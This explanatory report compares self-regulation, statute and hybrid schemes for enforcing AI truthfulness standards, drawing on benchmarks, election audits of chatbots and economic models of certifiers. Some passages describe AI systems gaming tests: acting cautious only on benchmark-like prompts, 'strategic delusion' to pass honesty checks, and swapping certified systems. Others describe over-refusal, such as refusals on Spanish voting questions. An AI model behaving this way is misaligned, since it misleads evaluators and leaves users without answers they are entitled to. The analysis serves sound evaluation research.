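# Enforcing truthfulness standards for AI: industry self-regulation, central law and combinations of the two

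## The two options and what they would enforce

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes make false statements. A truthfulness standard sets how much falsehood is acceptable in those statements. There are two broad ways to set and enforce one. Under self-regulation, AI companies write the rules, alone or through an industry body, and arrange for someone to check compliance. Under a statutory standard, a legislature or an agency acting for it writes the rules, and a regulator or court enforces them. In hybrid designs, private bodies write the rules or check compliance, and the state supervises those bodies or gives their decisions legal force.

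A small example of what is at stake in the choice comes from June 2026, when researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, asked six chatbots about the coming US midterm elections. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that Muse Spark, the model behind Meta's chatbot, twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026. The correct date was November 3, so a voter who trusted the answer would have turned up a day late. Such an answer is usually called a hallucination, meaning false or invented content that an AI system presents as fact.

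To prevent that answer under self-regulation, Meta could have set itself an accuracy target for election questions, or an industry body could have set one for its members. A private certifier could then have tested the answers before release and withheld its certificate until the dates were right. This depends on Meta having joined the scheme and on anyone caring about the certificate. A statutory standard would apply to Meta whether or not it agreed. A regulator could demand tests before release or fine the company afterwards, and a voter who missed the election might sue.

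The statute would have to be of a new kind, though. The Code of Virginia section *Communication of false information to registered voter* already makes it unlawful to give a voter false information about the date, time or place of an election, but only if the speaker knows that it is false and intends to impede the vote. (Virginia was not among the ten states in the ISD test, but its law is a clear example.) Presumably nobody at Meta knew that Muse Spark was giving out the wrong date or meant to keep voters at home. There is no agreement on whether Muse Spark itself can know or intend anything.

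In *Truthful AI*, written in the GPT-3 era, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) tried to close this gap by proposing a standard that requires no proof of intent or harm. They then surveyed the institutions that could enforce it.

### What would count as a violation

The proposal rests on a distinction between truthfulness and honesty. A system is truthful if it says only what is true, and honest if it says only what it believes. An honest system can therefore state falsehoods if it has false beliefs, so Muse Spark may have been entirely honest about November 4, if one can speak of its beliefs at all. Since no real system avoids every error, "truthful" in practice means that a system rarely states falsehoods.

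Evans and colleagues argue against relying only on a standard of honesty, which would forbid a system from saying what it does not believe, though this is how we usually judge whether a person is lying. Enforcing it would require someone to determine what the system believes, and a developer who wanted room to lie could build a system so opaque that the idea of belief barely applied to it. Responsibility can also be hard to assign when a system has many components. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something her colleagues know to be false, and a large network of AI systems could do the same without any part contradicting its own beliefs.

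If training rewards a system both for honesty and for some profitable falsehood, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". A sales system that sincerely believed its product had miraculous powers would pass every honesty test. Evans and colleagues would still let certifiers use honesty tests as supporting evidence, since a system whose statements match its beliefs is less likely to produce falsehoods optimised to do damage.

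Their objection to a harm test is mostly that harm takes much longer to investigate than falsehood. An investigator can check in seconds whether an AI gave a voter the wrong election date. Proving harm would also require finding out whether the voter read the answer, believed it, saw no other source, and missed the election because of it. Some victims never learn that they were misled.

The remaining possibility is a standard for the statements themselves. Evans and colleagues propose targeting negligent falsehoods, which are statements that a contemporary AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard cannot forbid all false statements, because neither the people checking nor the system can always identify them. What likelihood is unacceptable depends on the setting and on how confidently the system speaks. The comparison is with contemporary AI in general,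 because a company judged only against its own system could excuse itself by deploying a weak one. The standard therefore rises as AI improves. Penalties should increase steeply with the severity of the falsehood.

A system can always comply by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, so a chatbot would not have to give the election date. It could also state a minority view with a caveat, for example that the Earth seems flat to it but almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues wanted this leniency because evaluators also make mistakes, and a ban on minority views would make those mistakes hard to correct.

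An evaluator could test for negligence by putting the same question to other AI systems built for similar purposes. If almost all of them give a more truthful answer, or abstain, the original statement was negligent. Alternatively, evaluators could train a panel of benchmark systems to predict the accuracy scores that evaluators give, and fail any statement that both the evaluators and the panel score below a set threshold.

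The ISD results show where the comparison method works and where it fails. De la Fuente and colleagues name only Muse Spark for the November 4 error, and a chatbot with web search could easily have found the right date, so a finding of negligence looks safe. Negligence is harder to establish for the Pennsylvania error. A court ruled in 2025 that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope cannot by itself disqualify a mail ballot, but all six chatbots gave the old rule in English, Spanish or both. If they were compared only with one another, most would avoid a finding of negligence. Evans and colleagues foresaw this problem and propose that evaluators build their own comparison system, though they concede that this could be expensive across many domains.

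The standard also permits true statements that a system chooses in order to mislead. Users can partly address this by asking more questions, which Evans and colleagues call truthfulness amplification. For example, a user might ask whether an independent auditor would judge the last few answers misleading. A false "no" would itself be a negligent falsehood. This works only if the system is able and willing to answer such questions and the user thinks to ask them.

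### Certifiers and adjudicators

The governance proposal involves five roles. A developer builds the system. A certifier tests it, usually before release, and vouches that it meets the standard. A principal decides where the system runs and may set its goals, as a travel company does when it puts somebody else's model on its website. A user talks to the system. An adjudicator decides whether a challenged statement broke the standard. One organisation can hold several roles (Meta is both developer and principal of its own chatbot), and some roles may be unfilled.

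The developer is to blame for a negligent falsehood if it did not build the system to avoid falsehoods robustly, and the principal is to blame if its instructions caused the falsehood. If the falsehood came from an outside source that there was good reason to trust, it was probably not negligent, and nobody should be penalized.

Certification and adjudication need different things and fail in different ways. Evans and colleagues' comparison comes to roughly this:

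| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator needs to see | The whole system, before release | A record of statements and their context |
| What the evaluator must be able to do | Measure the truthfulness of a system | Judge large numbers of single statements |
| What else has to hold | Certified systems get different treatment from others, and the released system is the one that passed | People can challenge many statements, evaluators can gather local evidence, and violators face penalties |
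| What could go wrong | Certifiers hold back new designs that they cannot assess, or demand "brainwashed" systems | Poor judgements stifle original ideas, or somebody uses the process to censor individual claims |

A certifier has to judge a system by its answers to test inputs rather than by its real use. If a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in a thousand, estimating that rate takes thousands of test inputs, and they have to resemble what people will ask. The company may also release a different system from the one it submitted. Evans and colleagues know of no general technical way for a user to confirm which software is running on a remote server, so they propose occasional audits and severe penalties for substitution instead.

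A dispute in the autumn of 2026 illustrates this. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, described a study in which Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about a third of voting questions. Anthropic replied that part of the study had used an API, a connection for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said they had compared the API's answers with the website's and found them comparable. A certifier could expect to have this argument with many of the companies it failed.

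Adjudication deals with real conversations, which removes both problems. But it starts only after someone complains, and a voter who wrongly believes the election is on November 4 has no reason to complain until that day. Evans and colleagues suggest complementing both options with organisations that probe released systems for falsehoods and publish the results, much as consumer groups test appliances. The ISD researchers did something close to this without any official standing.

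### Voluntary rules, compulsory rules and gatekeepers

Either kind of evaluation can serve a voluntary scheme or a compulsory one. In a voluntary scheme, developers apply to a body for certificates and display them if they pass. The same body might hear complaints and revoke certificates. The scheme relies on customers preferring certified systems, and Evans and colleagues doubt that this preference will be strong enough unless society expects AI to be truthful. Customers cannot pay to avoid falsehoods they don't notice. Truthful systems also raise general trust, which benefits people who never bought them, and research on truthful design helps competitors as much as the firm that funds it. The paper compares this to corruption, which persists at very different levels in different countries even though customers would presumably rather deal with honest firms. The comparison shows that market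 pressure can fail, but not how badly it would fail for chatbots.

Compulsory standards apply by default to every system in a domain, such as an app store, an industry like travel sales, or a whole country with licensed exceptions (for example, for researchers who study lying systems). Users then don't need to look for certificates. A wider domain increases both the benefit of a good rule and the damage from a bad one. Compliance may be too expensive, repeal may be slow, and regulated companies or political interests may gain control of the standard or its enforcer, which is known as capture.

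How well either option would work depends largely on how many AI systems can make plausible statements. If there are few, the rule has to cover only a few controllers, and company values, commercial advantage or national law could each be enough to enforce it. Evans and colleagues expected few such systems at first and many in the medium term, since other groups often copied or openly released leading results within months. If there are many, some developers will not share the norms, some buyers will want systems that lie, customers will struggle to compare products on truthfulness, and a law that binds local companies may not reach foreign ones.

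For the crowded world, they look to gatekeepers, companies such as app store owners that decide which AI systems reach users through their platforms. A gatekeeper could admit only systems that meet the standard, and most users would not need to know about it. Developers experience this as compulsion even though no state is involved, so enforcement by industry is not always voluntary. This approach is limited because a chatbot on the open web does not need an app store's permission.

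Evans and colleagues thought that industry-led regulation, central law or something in between could each significantly increase the average truthfulness of AI. They declined to say which form was most appropriate and asked for small experiments. One mixture they mention is a regulatory market, in which government sets a compulsory standard and authorises competing private regulators to enforce it. The idea is a forerunner of the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a state approves to assess AI systems against set criteria.

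### Average truthfulness

Comparing the arrangements calls for a common measure. Average truthfulness is the share of all AI statements reaching users that are true, with each system weighted by how much people use it. The arithmetic is simpler for the other side of the coin, the average rate of falsehood F:

F = sum over all systems of (share of use × rate of falsehood)

Average truthfulness is 1 − F. The weights matter because systems differ. In the ISD test, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of ordinary voter questions in English, and Muse Spark to 61%. If users moved from one to the other, the quality of the answers the public gets would change even if neither company changed its model.

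Evans and colleagues mention two kinds of progress in passing. Most systems might go from one negligent falsehood in five statements to one in ten, or the share of systems meeting a high standard in some domain might go from 0% to 5%. These sound comparable, but their effects on the average are far apart. Take a starting rate of 20% for every system, and suppose that 5% of use moves to certified systems with a rate of 1%:

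F = 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 1% = 19.05%

If instead every system improves to 10%, F is 10%. Certified systems alone would need about 53% of all use to match that. The gain from certification is even smaller if certificates mainly attract careful people who already used better systems. If the 5% came from systems with a 10% rate, and the overall average had been 20%, F would fall only to 19.55%.

The same arithmetic extends to any rule, compulsory or voluntary. Let c be the share of use that the rule covers, k the share of covered use that runs on complying systems, d the drop in the falsehood rate when a system complies, and m the share of all use that leaves covered systems for uncovered ones. With a common starting rate f₀,

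F = f₀ − (c − m) × k × d

Suppose a law covers 90% of use, but a tenth of all use then moves to systems outside the law, leaving 80% covered. If systems with 80% of the covered use comply, and compliance lowers their rate from 20% to 10%, then F = 20% − 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 points = 13.6%. This assumes that the users who move choose systems no worse than the ones they left. If they move to systems with a 30% rate, F is 14.6%.

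The formula alone does not show whether self-regulation or law works better, so comparing them requires evidence on all four quantities. A voluntary scheme may have a large d but a tiny c, while a law may have a large c but lose much of it through weak compliance or users who go elsewhere.

F has another weakness besides the difficulty of deciding what is true. As Evans and colleagues point out, a system can lower its rate of falsehoods without correcting any errors, either by saying nothing or by padding its answers with obvious truths. Any serious use of F therefore also needs a check that systems still answer the questions people ask.

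### Being able to rely on a system

Many of the benefits that Evans and colleagues hope for require more than better average truthfulness, because users must be able to rely on what a particular system tells them. Examples include AI systems that broker deals between strangers or write literature reviews that a scientist can use unchecked. Users who cannot tell a system's true statements from its false ones must either believe some false statements or reject some true ones.

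By this measure, the ranking of the two worked examples reverses. If every system improves to a 10% falsehood rate, someone who needs ten independent statements to be right has about a 65% chance of meeting at least one falsehood, and still has to check everything. If F is stuck at 19.05%, the few who use certified systems face a chance of just under 10%, and for many purposes they could stop checking. A compulsory standard could give everyone in a domain the same assurance, but only if it required a rate near 1%.

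Reliance therefore depends on the proportion of systems promising truthfulness that deliver it, which barely affects the average. Suppose half of all certified use ran on systems that still produced falsehoods 20% of the time. F would rise from 19.05% to about 19.5%, which hardly anyone would notice. But a user who trusted the certificate would meet falsehoods 10.5% of the time, slightly more often than an ordinary user would if there were no certificates and every system had improved to 10%.

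## Measurements of how often AI systems say false things

Certificates and fines do little good if the enforcer cannot tell which systems meet the standard. Even a certifier with no financial reason to pass a bad system could pass one by mistake, and so could a regulator. Researchers mainly check systems by running a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, or by auditing a finished product, which means questioning it roughly as a customer would.

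### A benchmark of difficult facts

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and discards those that are ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short answer. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The model has no web search, and the testers tell it to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades the answers.

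Artificial Analysis then computes two figures:

Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + abstentions)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those that the model answered wrongly, rather than partly correctly or not at all. A model can therefore have a lower hallucination rate than another even if a larger share of its answers are false. Of two models from 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, and Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of about 49%, calculated from its accuracy of 36% and its net score of 4.8. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% wrongly. Leaving out partial answers, 58% of Haiku's answers were false, compared with 46% of Opus's.

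In autumn 2026, the rates of leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at the low end. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably knows very little and declines most questions, is just behind them at 8%. The firm's November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% when running at maximum effort.

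Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. The difference means that it was wrong on about 12% of all questions, or roughly 57% of those it did not get right, though rounding could shift the 57% figure by several points. An enforcer who capped the hallucination rate at 10% would therefore pass LFM3-1.7B and fail the model with the best net score. The top net score was 4.8 when the benchmark launched, and Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is larger than the scores suggest.

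The hallucination rate is also an odd target because it can rise when a model answers more questions correctly. If Fable 5.2 gave a correct answer to one more question per hundred instead of abstaining, it would have 80 right answers and the same 12 wrong ones, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. This could already matter for rankings. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and the non-hallucination rate for 5%. If the index simply adds the two, the extra correct answer would add 0.10 points to Fable's score for accuracy and subtract about 0.14 for the higher hallucination rate. An enforcer would do better to set a maximum for the share of questions answered falsely and a separate minimum for the share answered correctly.

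The questions behind these figures are deliberately hard. People mostly ask easier ones, often using systems that can search the web, so none of the figures is an estimate of average truthfulness.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace much of language models' guessing to the way developers test them. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. Some errors arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

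Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know. But most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention. A model with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining. If it is 10% sure of an answer, for example, guessing earns it a tenth of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though under its scoring guide an abstention might still rank below a passable answer containing hallucinations. A developer that competes on such tests ends up selecting models that guess when they are unsure.

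Their remedy is a penalty for errors. Choose a confidence threshold t, and award 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error. A system that believes its answer has probability p of being correct can expect, if it answers,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A system should therefore answer only when its confidence p exceeds the threshold t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, although the paper's text gives 2, which does not match its formula. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so the system should answer. At 70% confidence, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the system should abstain.

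The choice of t has a large effect on what users get. Take a system that judges its own confidence perfectly and faces 100 questions. It is 98% sure of its answer on 50 of them, 80% sure on 20, 60% sure on 20 and 20% sure on the last 10. If it simply maximises its score, the results are:

| Scoring rule | Correct | False | Declined | False share of answers given | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
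| No penalty for errors | 79 | 21 | 0 | 21% | 100% |
| Error costs 1 (t = 0.5) | 77 | 13 | 10 | 14% | 57% |
| Error costs 3 (t = 0.75) | 65 | 5 | 30 | 7% | 14% |
| Error costs 9 (t = 0.9) | 49 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 2% |
| Errors cost points, correct answers earn none | 0 | 0 | 100 | none given | 0% |

The first step removes eight false answers and only two correct ones. Moving from t = 0.75 to t = 0.9 removes only four more false answers, along with 16 correct ones. That might be worthwhile for a question about a voting deadline, where a voter can look up the date elsewhere, but not for somebody who wants ideas for a novel. An enforcer who picks t gives a numerical meaning to "unacceptably" in the definition of a negligent falsehood. AA-Omniscience's net score uses t = 0.5, which is lenient for a legal standard.

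Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the confidence threshold, t, in each question. An enforcer could then test a system by asking it the same questions at several thresholds. If the system follows the instructions and judges its confidence well, fewer than a quarter of the answers it gives at t = 0.75 should be wrong, and fewer than a tenth at t = 0.9. The test would quickly expose a system that guesses regardless of the threshold. The method suits questions with a single answer, but it is of little use for a long biography with one wrong date or an answer that hedges. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting everything into right, wrong and "don't know" is crude.

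Excessive refusal is a risk. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 on the original AA-Omniscience and ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. None of those models came close to this, and even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

*Know2Guess* (2026) tests models on a mix of questions they should answer and questions on which they should abstain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, abstained every time it should have, but it also declined 36% of the questions it was expected to answer. The newer Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the questions where it should have and declined fewer than 6% of the others. An enforcer who scored only the abstentions would prefer the older model, even though the newer model's results show that most of the older model's unnecessary refusals were avoidable.

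### Audits of chatbots on voting and news

Audits come closer to what users see. The October 2026 study that led to Anthropic's dispute over its developer interface covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Gardner (2026), who founded Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, gives the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

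In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's error rate was about a third, Copilot's about a quarter and ChatGPT's about a tenth. McQue's report for NPR included Anthropic's objection and a reply from Microsoft, which said that it had improved Copilot's election answers. If it had, publicity led to better answers without a certifier or a regulator.

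The 13.9% describes the answers that researchers collected, not those that voters received. An average weighted by use would probably be lower, because ChatGPT has many more users than Claude or Copilot, which together produced three quarters of the clear errors. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish met with a refusal, an error message or no answer, against 14% for the same questions in English. A standard that counted only falsehoods would not capture this difference.

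Chatbots did much better in another election audit. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found verifiable errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in autumn 2025, but none in 402 responses in January and February 2026.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. States United asked standard questions, such as how to register or when the primary takes place, in only three states. The October researchers used whatever people type into Google. The zero is also partly due to responses that contained no claims and so could not contain false ones. During the study, Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with bare lists of links, which made up at least 79 of the 402 responses. Without them, at most about 320 responses remain, and finding no false claims in 320 responses cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 1%.

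Measured error rates also depend on what auditors count. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, while 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Most of the failures in the second figure fall outside a truthfulness standard. The 36% figure may also sound worse than it is, because it counts answers, and a long answer makes many claims. If an answer makes 22 independent claims and each is 98% likely to be true, it has a 36% chance of containing an error. To be equally strict, a limit on the share of claims that are false would therefore have to be much lower than a limit on the share of answers that contain a false claim.

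AI systems tend to do worse on harder or more obscure questions. The newsletter Anchor Change reports that when the think tank Demos tested AI services on three real Scottish constituencies, they gave misinformation in response to 34% of the questions. The services invented scandals and wrongly told people that they needed identification to vote. The newsletter guesses that AI companies had given the Scottish election low priority.

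Chatbots also made errors on detailed requests when *The Washington Post* had six of them make voter guides for addresses in every US county. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) report that ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and that the chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time. These errors occurred even though OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply trusted election information.

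Whether error rates rise or fall depends on the test. States United's error rates fell to zero, but NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots made false claims in response to 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (cited in The Next Web, *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, 2026).

An error rate means little without the questions behind it, and a voter would learn very little from a general certificate of truthfulness. Anthropic's models have the best net scores on AA-Omniscience, yet Claude did much worse than ChatGPT on voting logistics, although the versions and settings may have differed. An enforcer concerned with voting information would therefore have to test systems on that subject. Comparisons between systems within one audit are more useful than comparisons across audits, because every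 system gets the same questions and graders.

### Who decides what is false

All these figures depend on a grader, human or automated. Jackson and colleagues compared four AI models' grades with human grades and chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it matched them best. The best of the four could still make many mistakes, and choosing it meant that a Google model graded Google's models along with everyone else's. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks, four of which use AI models for some or all of the grading, and warn that such graders may occasionally mark a bluffed wrong answer as correct.

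Short answers are easy to grade when there is a reference solution. Human graders can more reasonably disagree about whether a claim is misleading than about whether a date is wrong, and this judgement affects the results considerably. Across all of Gardner's questions, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear factual error or a misleading claim.

Small grading errors matter most when the standard is strict. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of true statements and overlooks 10% of false ones. If 20% of a system's statements were false, the grader would flag 19.6%, which is close. But if only 1% were false, it would flag 2.9%, and most of the flagged statements would be true. That is a problem for a certificate that would let users stop checking, since it requires a false-statement rate near 1%. A sensible enforcer would have people recheck every flagged statement,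 or about 3% of all statements in the second case. Rechecking would not catch the false statements the grader overlooked.

Even with better grading, an assessor can compare a statement only with what they believe or can look up, not with the truth itself. In practice, a truthfulness standard therefore tests whether statements are credible to the assessor, and a developer who trains a system to pass will get a system that is good at being credible. The easiest way to be credible is usually to be right, but an assessor with an old Pennsylvania voting guide would have marked the outdated rule on envelope dates as correct and failed any chatbot that gave the new one.

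Defenders of a standard can reply that egregious errors remain easy to detect, and the audits mostly support this. Anyone with the official list of races can see that Missouri has no Senate election. States United checked each claim against the websites of the state authorities that run the elections. When assessors use a record like that, a developer cannot make a wrong date look right, so the claims that look credible to the assessors are the true ones.

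The reply is weaker in other cases. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots often took their mistakes from websites that appeared to be partly written by AI, and an assessor who checks a claim with a quick web search may find the same page. On research questions, the system may be more accurate than the person grading it. Some misleading answers contain nothing false. When States United asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, 88.9% of its lists left out declared candidates, though everyone listed was real.

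Suppose 20% of a system's statements are false and assessors can recognise half of those. If the developer removes only the recognisable ones, the measured rate falls from 10% to zero while the true rate falls from 20% to about 10%. Users are still much better off, unless they stop checking statements themselves because of the perfect score. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit what a certificate promises, for example to agreement with official election records on dates and deadlines, but those should still be checked.

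### Known tests and changing products

Once a test decides who may sell a product, developers will prepare for it. The crudest way is to train on the published questions. AA-Omniscience has a public and a private set of questions, and in October 2026 Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the two. The scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public set, so there was no sign that memorising it had helped any of them. The comparison cannot detect subtler preparation, because the private questions have the same form. A developer could train a model to be cautious whenever a prompt looks like this benchmark, which would improve both scores without noticeably changing the answers ordinary users get.

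Results also call for caution when a company writes the test for its own model. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google's own model leads the factuality benchmark Google created. Google kept a set of questions private and accepted outside models, which makes the result more believable. The same caution applies to the hallucination figures companies publish about their own products.

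Even an honest test may not measure the product people use. Proof News reported in 2024 that Anthropic and Meta had said their chatbots' election safeguards did not carry over to their developer interfaces, and in 2026 Anthropic similarly complained that researchers had tested its developer interface. An assessor who tests through such an interface may fail a product whose public version would pass. The public version may also be worse in some other respect, so the only safe course is to test that version. Results also depend on settings: Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 4% is for medium effort, and Artificial Analysis's October 2026 post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave 11% for high effort.

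Products also change after they are tested. In late January 2026, Google's AI answers to States United's election questions averaged 224.5 words. From about February 2, many of them shrank to nine words and a list of links, and on some later days the summaries came back. A certificate issued in January would soon have described a product that voters could no longer count on seeing. Repeated sampling by outsiders suits such products better. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google's AI Overviews over 40 days in March and April 2026. An election audit that sampled this way could have caught the February change within a day or two.

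## Economic models of certifiers, industry bodies and fines

Even a perfect test of truthfulness would need someone with a reason to run it honestly and act on the result. Certifiers depend on fees, industry bodies serve their members, and companies weigh the cost of complying against the likely fine. Economists have modelled all of these situations, but mostly for other industries, so their conclusions apply to AI only to the extent that their assumptions do.

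### Buyers who cannot see quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, gives a simple version. Each product has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a fully informed buyer would pay that amount. Since buyers cannot tell the products apart, they pay the average, 0.5, for each, and a seller whose product is worth 0.9 gets the same as one whose product is worth 0.1. If the best sellers can do better by keeping their goods, they leave the market, the average falls, and the next best have a reason to leave too.

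By the same logic, a developer who spends money to halve a chatbot's falsehood rate earns nothing extra if subscribers cannot see the difference. In practice, subscribers can see some of it, because they catch some errors and outsiders publish test scores. Buyers in Strausz's model learn the true quality once they have used the product, but someone who never checks a chatbot's answer may never learn that it was false, so AI is a harder case in this respect.

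### How much a certifier reveals

A certifier could fix the problem by testing each product and announcing the result. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, asked what a profit-maximising certifier would announce. In the settings he studied, a monopolist does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

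A numerical example from Strausz's market helps to explain the monopoly result. Suppose testing is free and the certifier announces exact qualities. Its best price is then 0.25, at which only the better half of sellers buy certification, so it earns an average of 0.125 per product. Now suppose it gives every seller the same certificate. If buyers assume that anything without one is worthless, each seller will pay up to 0.5 for it. The certifier then earns four times as much, although buyers learn nothing about quality from the certificate.

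This result assumes that quality is fixed, but AI developers choose how hard to work on truthfulness. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that producers have a reason to improve only if the certifier reveals something about quality. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) finds that when producers choose their quality, a certifier raises it, though not as far as full information would. If the pass mark is a 10% rate of false statements, a developer whose system states falsehoods 12% of the time has a reason to cut that rate to 10% but no reason to cut it further.

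A law can require more detail than a certifier would volunteer. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide gives the product's energy use and expected cost. An AI version of EnergyGuide would give the error rate and refusal rate for each subject. Even without a law, an AI certifier would find it hard to keep scores secret, because anyone can question a released chatbot. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue and States United questioned chatbots without needing the companies to take part.

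Certificates also affect the companies that lack them. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that certification can make the market for uncertified goods collapse and leave society worse off. The harm comes mostly from changes in the market rather than the cost of testing. A small developer with a truthful chatbot could lose its customers this way if it couldn't afford a certificate.

### When a paid certifier stays honest

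So far the certifier has told the truth. Strausz then lets it take bribes. A seller with a poor product can pay for a false top grade, which also saves the certifier the cost of a test. Buyers discover the deception after using the product and never trust that certifier again. The certifier therefore stays honest only if its future profits are worth at least as much as the largest bribe. Rearranged, Strausz's condition is

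(1 − 2p)(p − c) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ λ(1 − p)

Here p is the price of a certificate, c is the cost of a test, 1 − 2p is the share of sellers who buy honest certification, and δ is the value today of one dollar of next period's profit. A seller will pay up to 1 − p for the false grade, and λ is the fraction of that payment that benefits the certifier. λ is 1 for cash and lower for less efficient favours, such as a consulting contract.

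With free tests and cash bribes, a certifier that charges 0.25 expects a profit of 0.125 per period and can be offered a bribe of 0.75. It will refuse the bribe only if its future business is worth at least six periods of profit. At a price of 0.1, the requirement rises to more than eleven periods, so a certifier with low prices is easier to bribe. The safest price is about 0.29, which is above the price that maximises profit. Raising the price to that level reduces the certifier's profit only slightly and lowers the bribe a cheat will pay.

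Competition makes it harder for certifiers to stay honest. If two certifiers split the work at a price of 0.25, each earns half as much per period while the bribe stays the same, so each will refuse the bribe only if its future profits are worth at least twelve periods of this smaller profit. Strausz concludes that price competition tends to leave a single certifier. He also questions the US law that separated accounting from consulting after Enron's collapse, since an auditor with less future income has less to lose by cheating.

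For AI, the model's weakest assumption is that buyers always discover false certificates. If they discovered only one in ten, the required six periods would become sixty. The model also assumes each seller appears only once, so no seller can threaten to take next year's business elsewhere. A certifier of chatbots would depend on a few large developers who return with each new version, and it might go easy on them even without a bribe.

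In an extension of the model, a company that sells often enough can build its own reputation for honest claims about its products, so developers that sell all the time could in principle do without a certifier. But this too works only if customers notice when the claims are false.

Stahl and Strausz (2012), in *Certification in Concentrated Markets*, argue against the remedy of making buyers pay for certification, because a seller who volunteers for a test signals quality, whereas a buyer who orders one only inspects the product. Their argument holds other things equal, including the risk of capture. The field experiment on auditors' incentives in the next section gives more direct evidence on capture.

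Another possible remedy is to make certifiers pay for their mistakes. In *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston model organisations that need certificates before anyone will believe their statements. If the organisations must have certification whatever it costs, making certifiers more liable reduces outsiders' trust. Making organisations liable for their own false statements strongly deters such statements and increases trust. For chatbots, this favours fining the developer over suing the certifier.

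### Industry bodies that fear the government

A whole industry may adopt rules to avoid legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who can obtain legislation but must spend resources to campaign for it. Companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily giving consumers enough that the further gains from legislation would not justify the spending.

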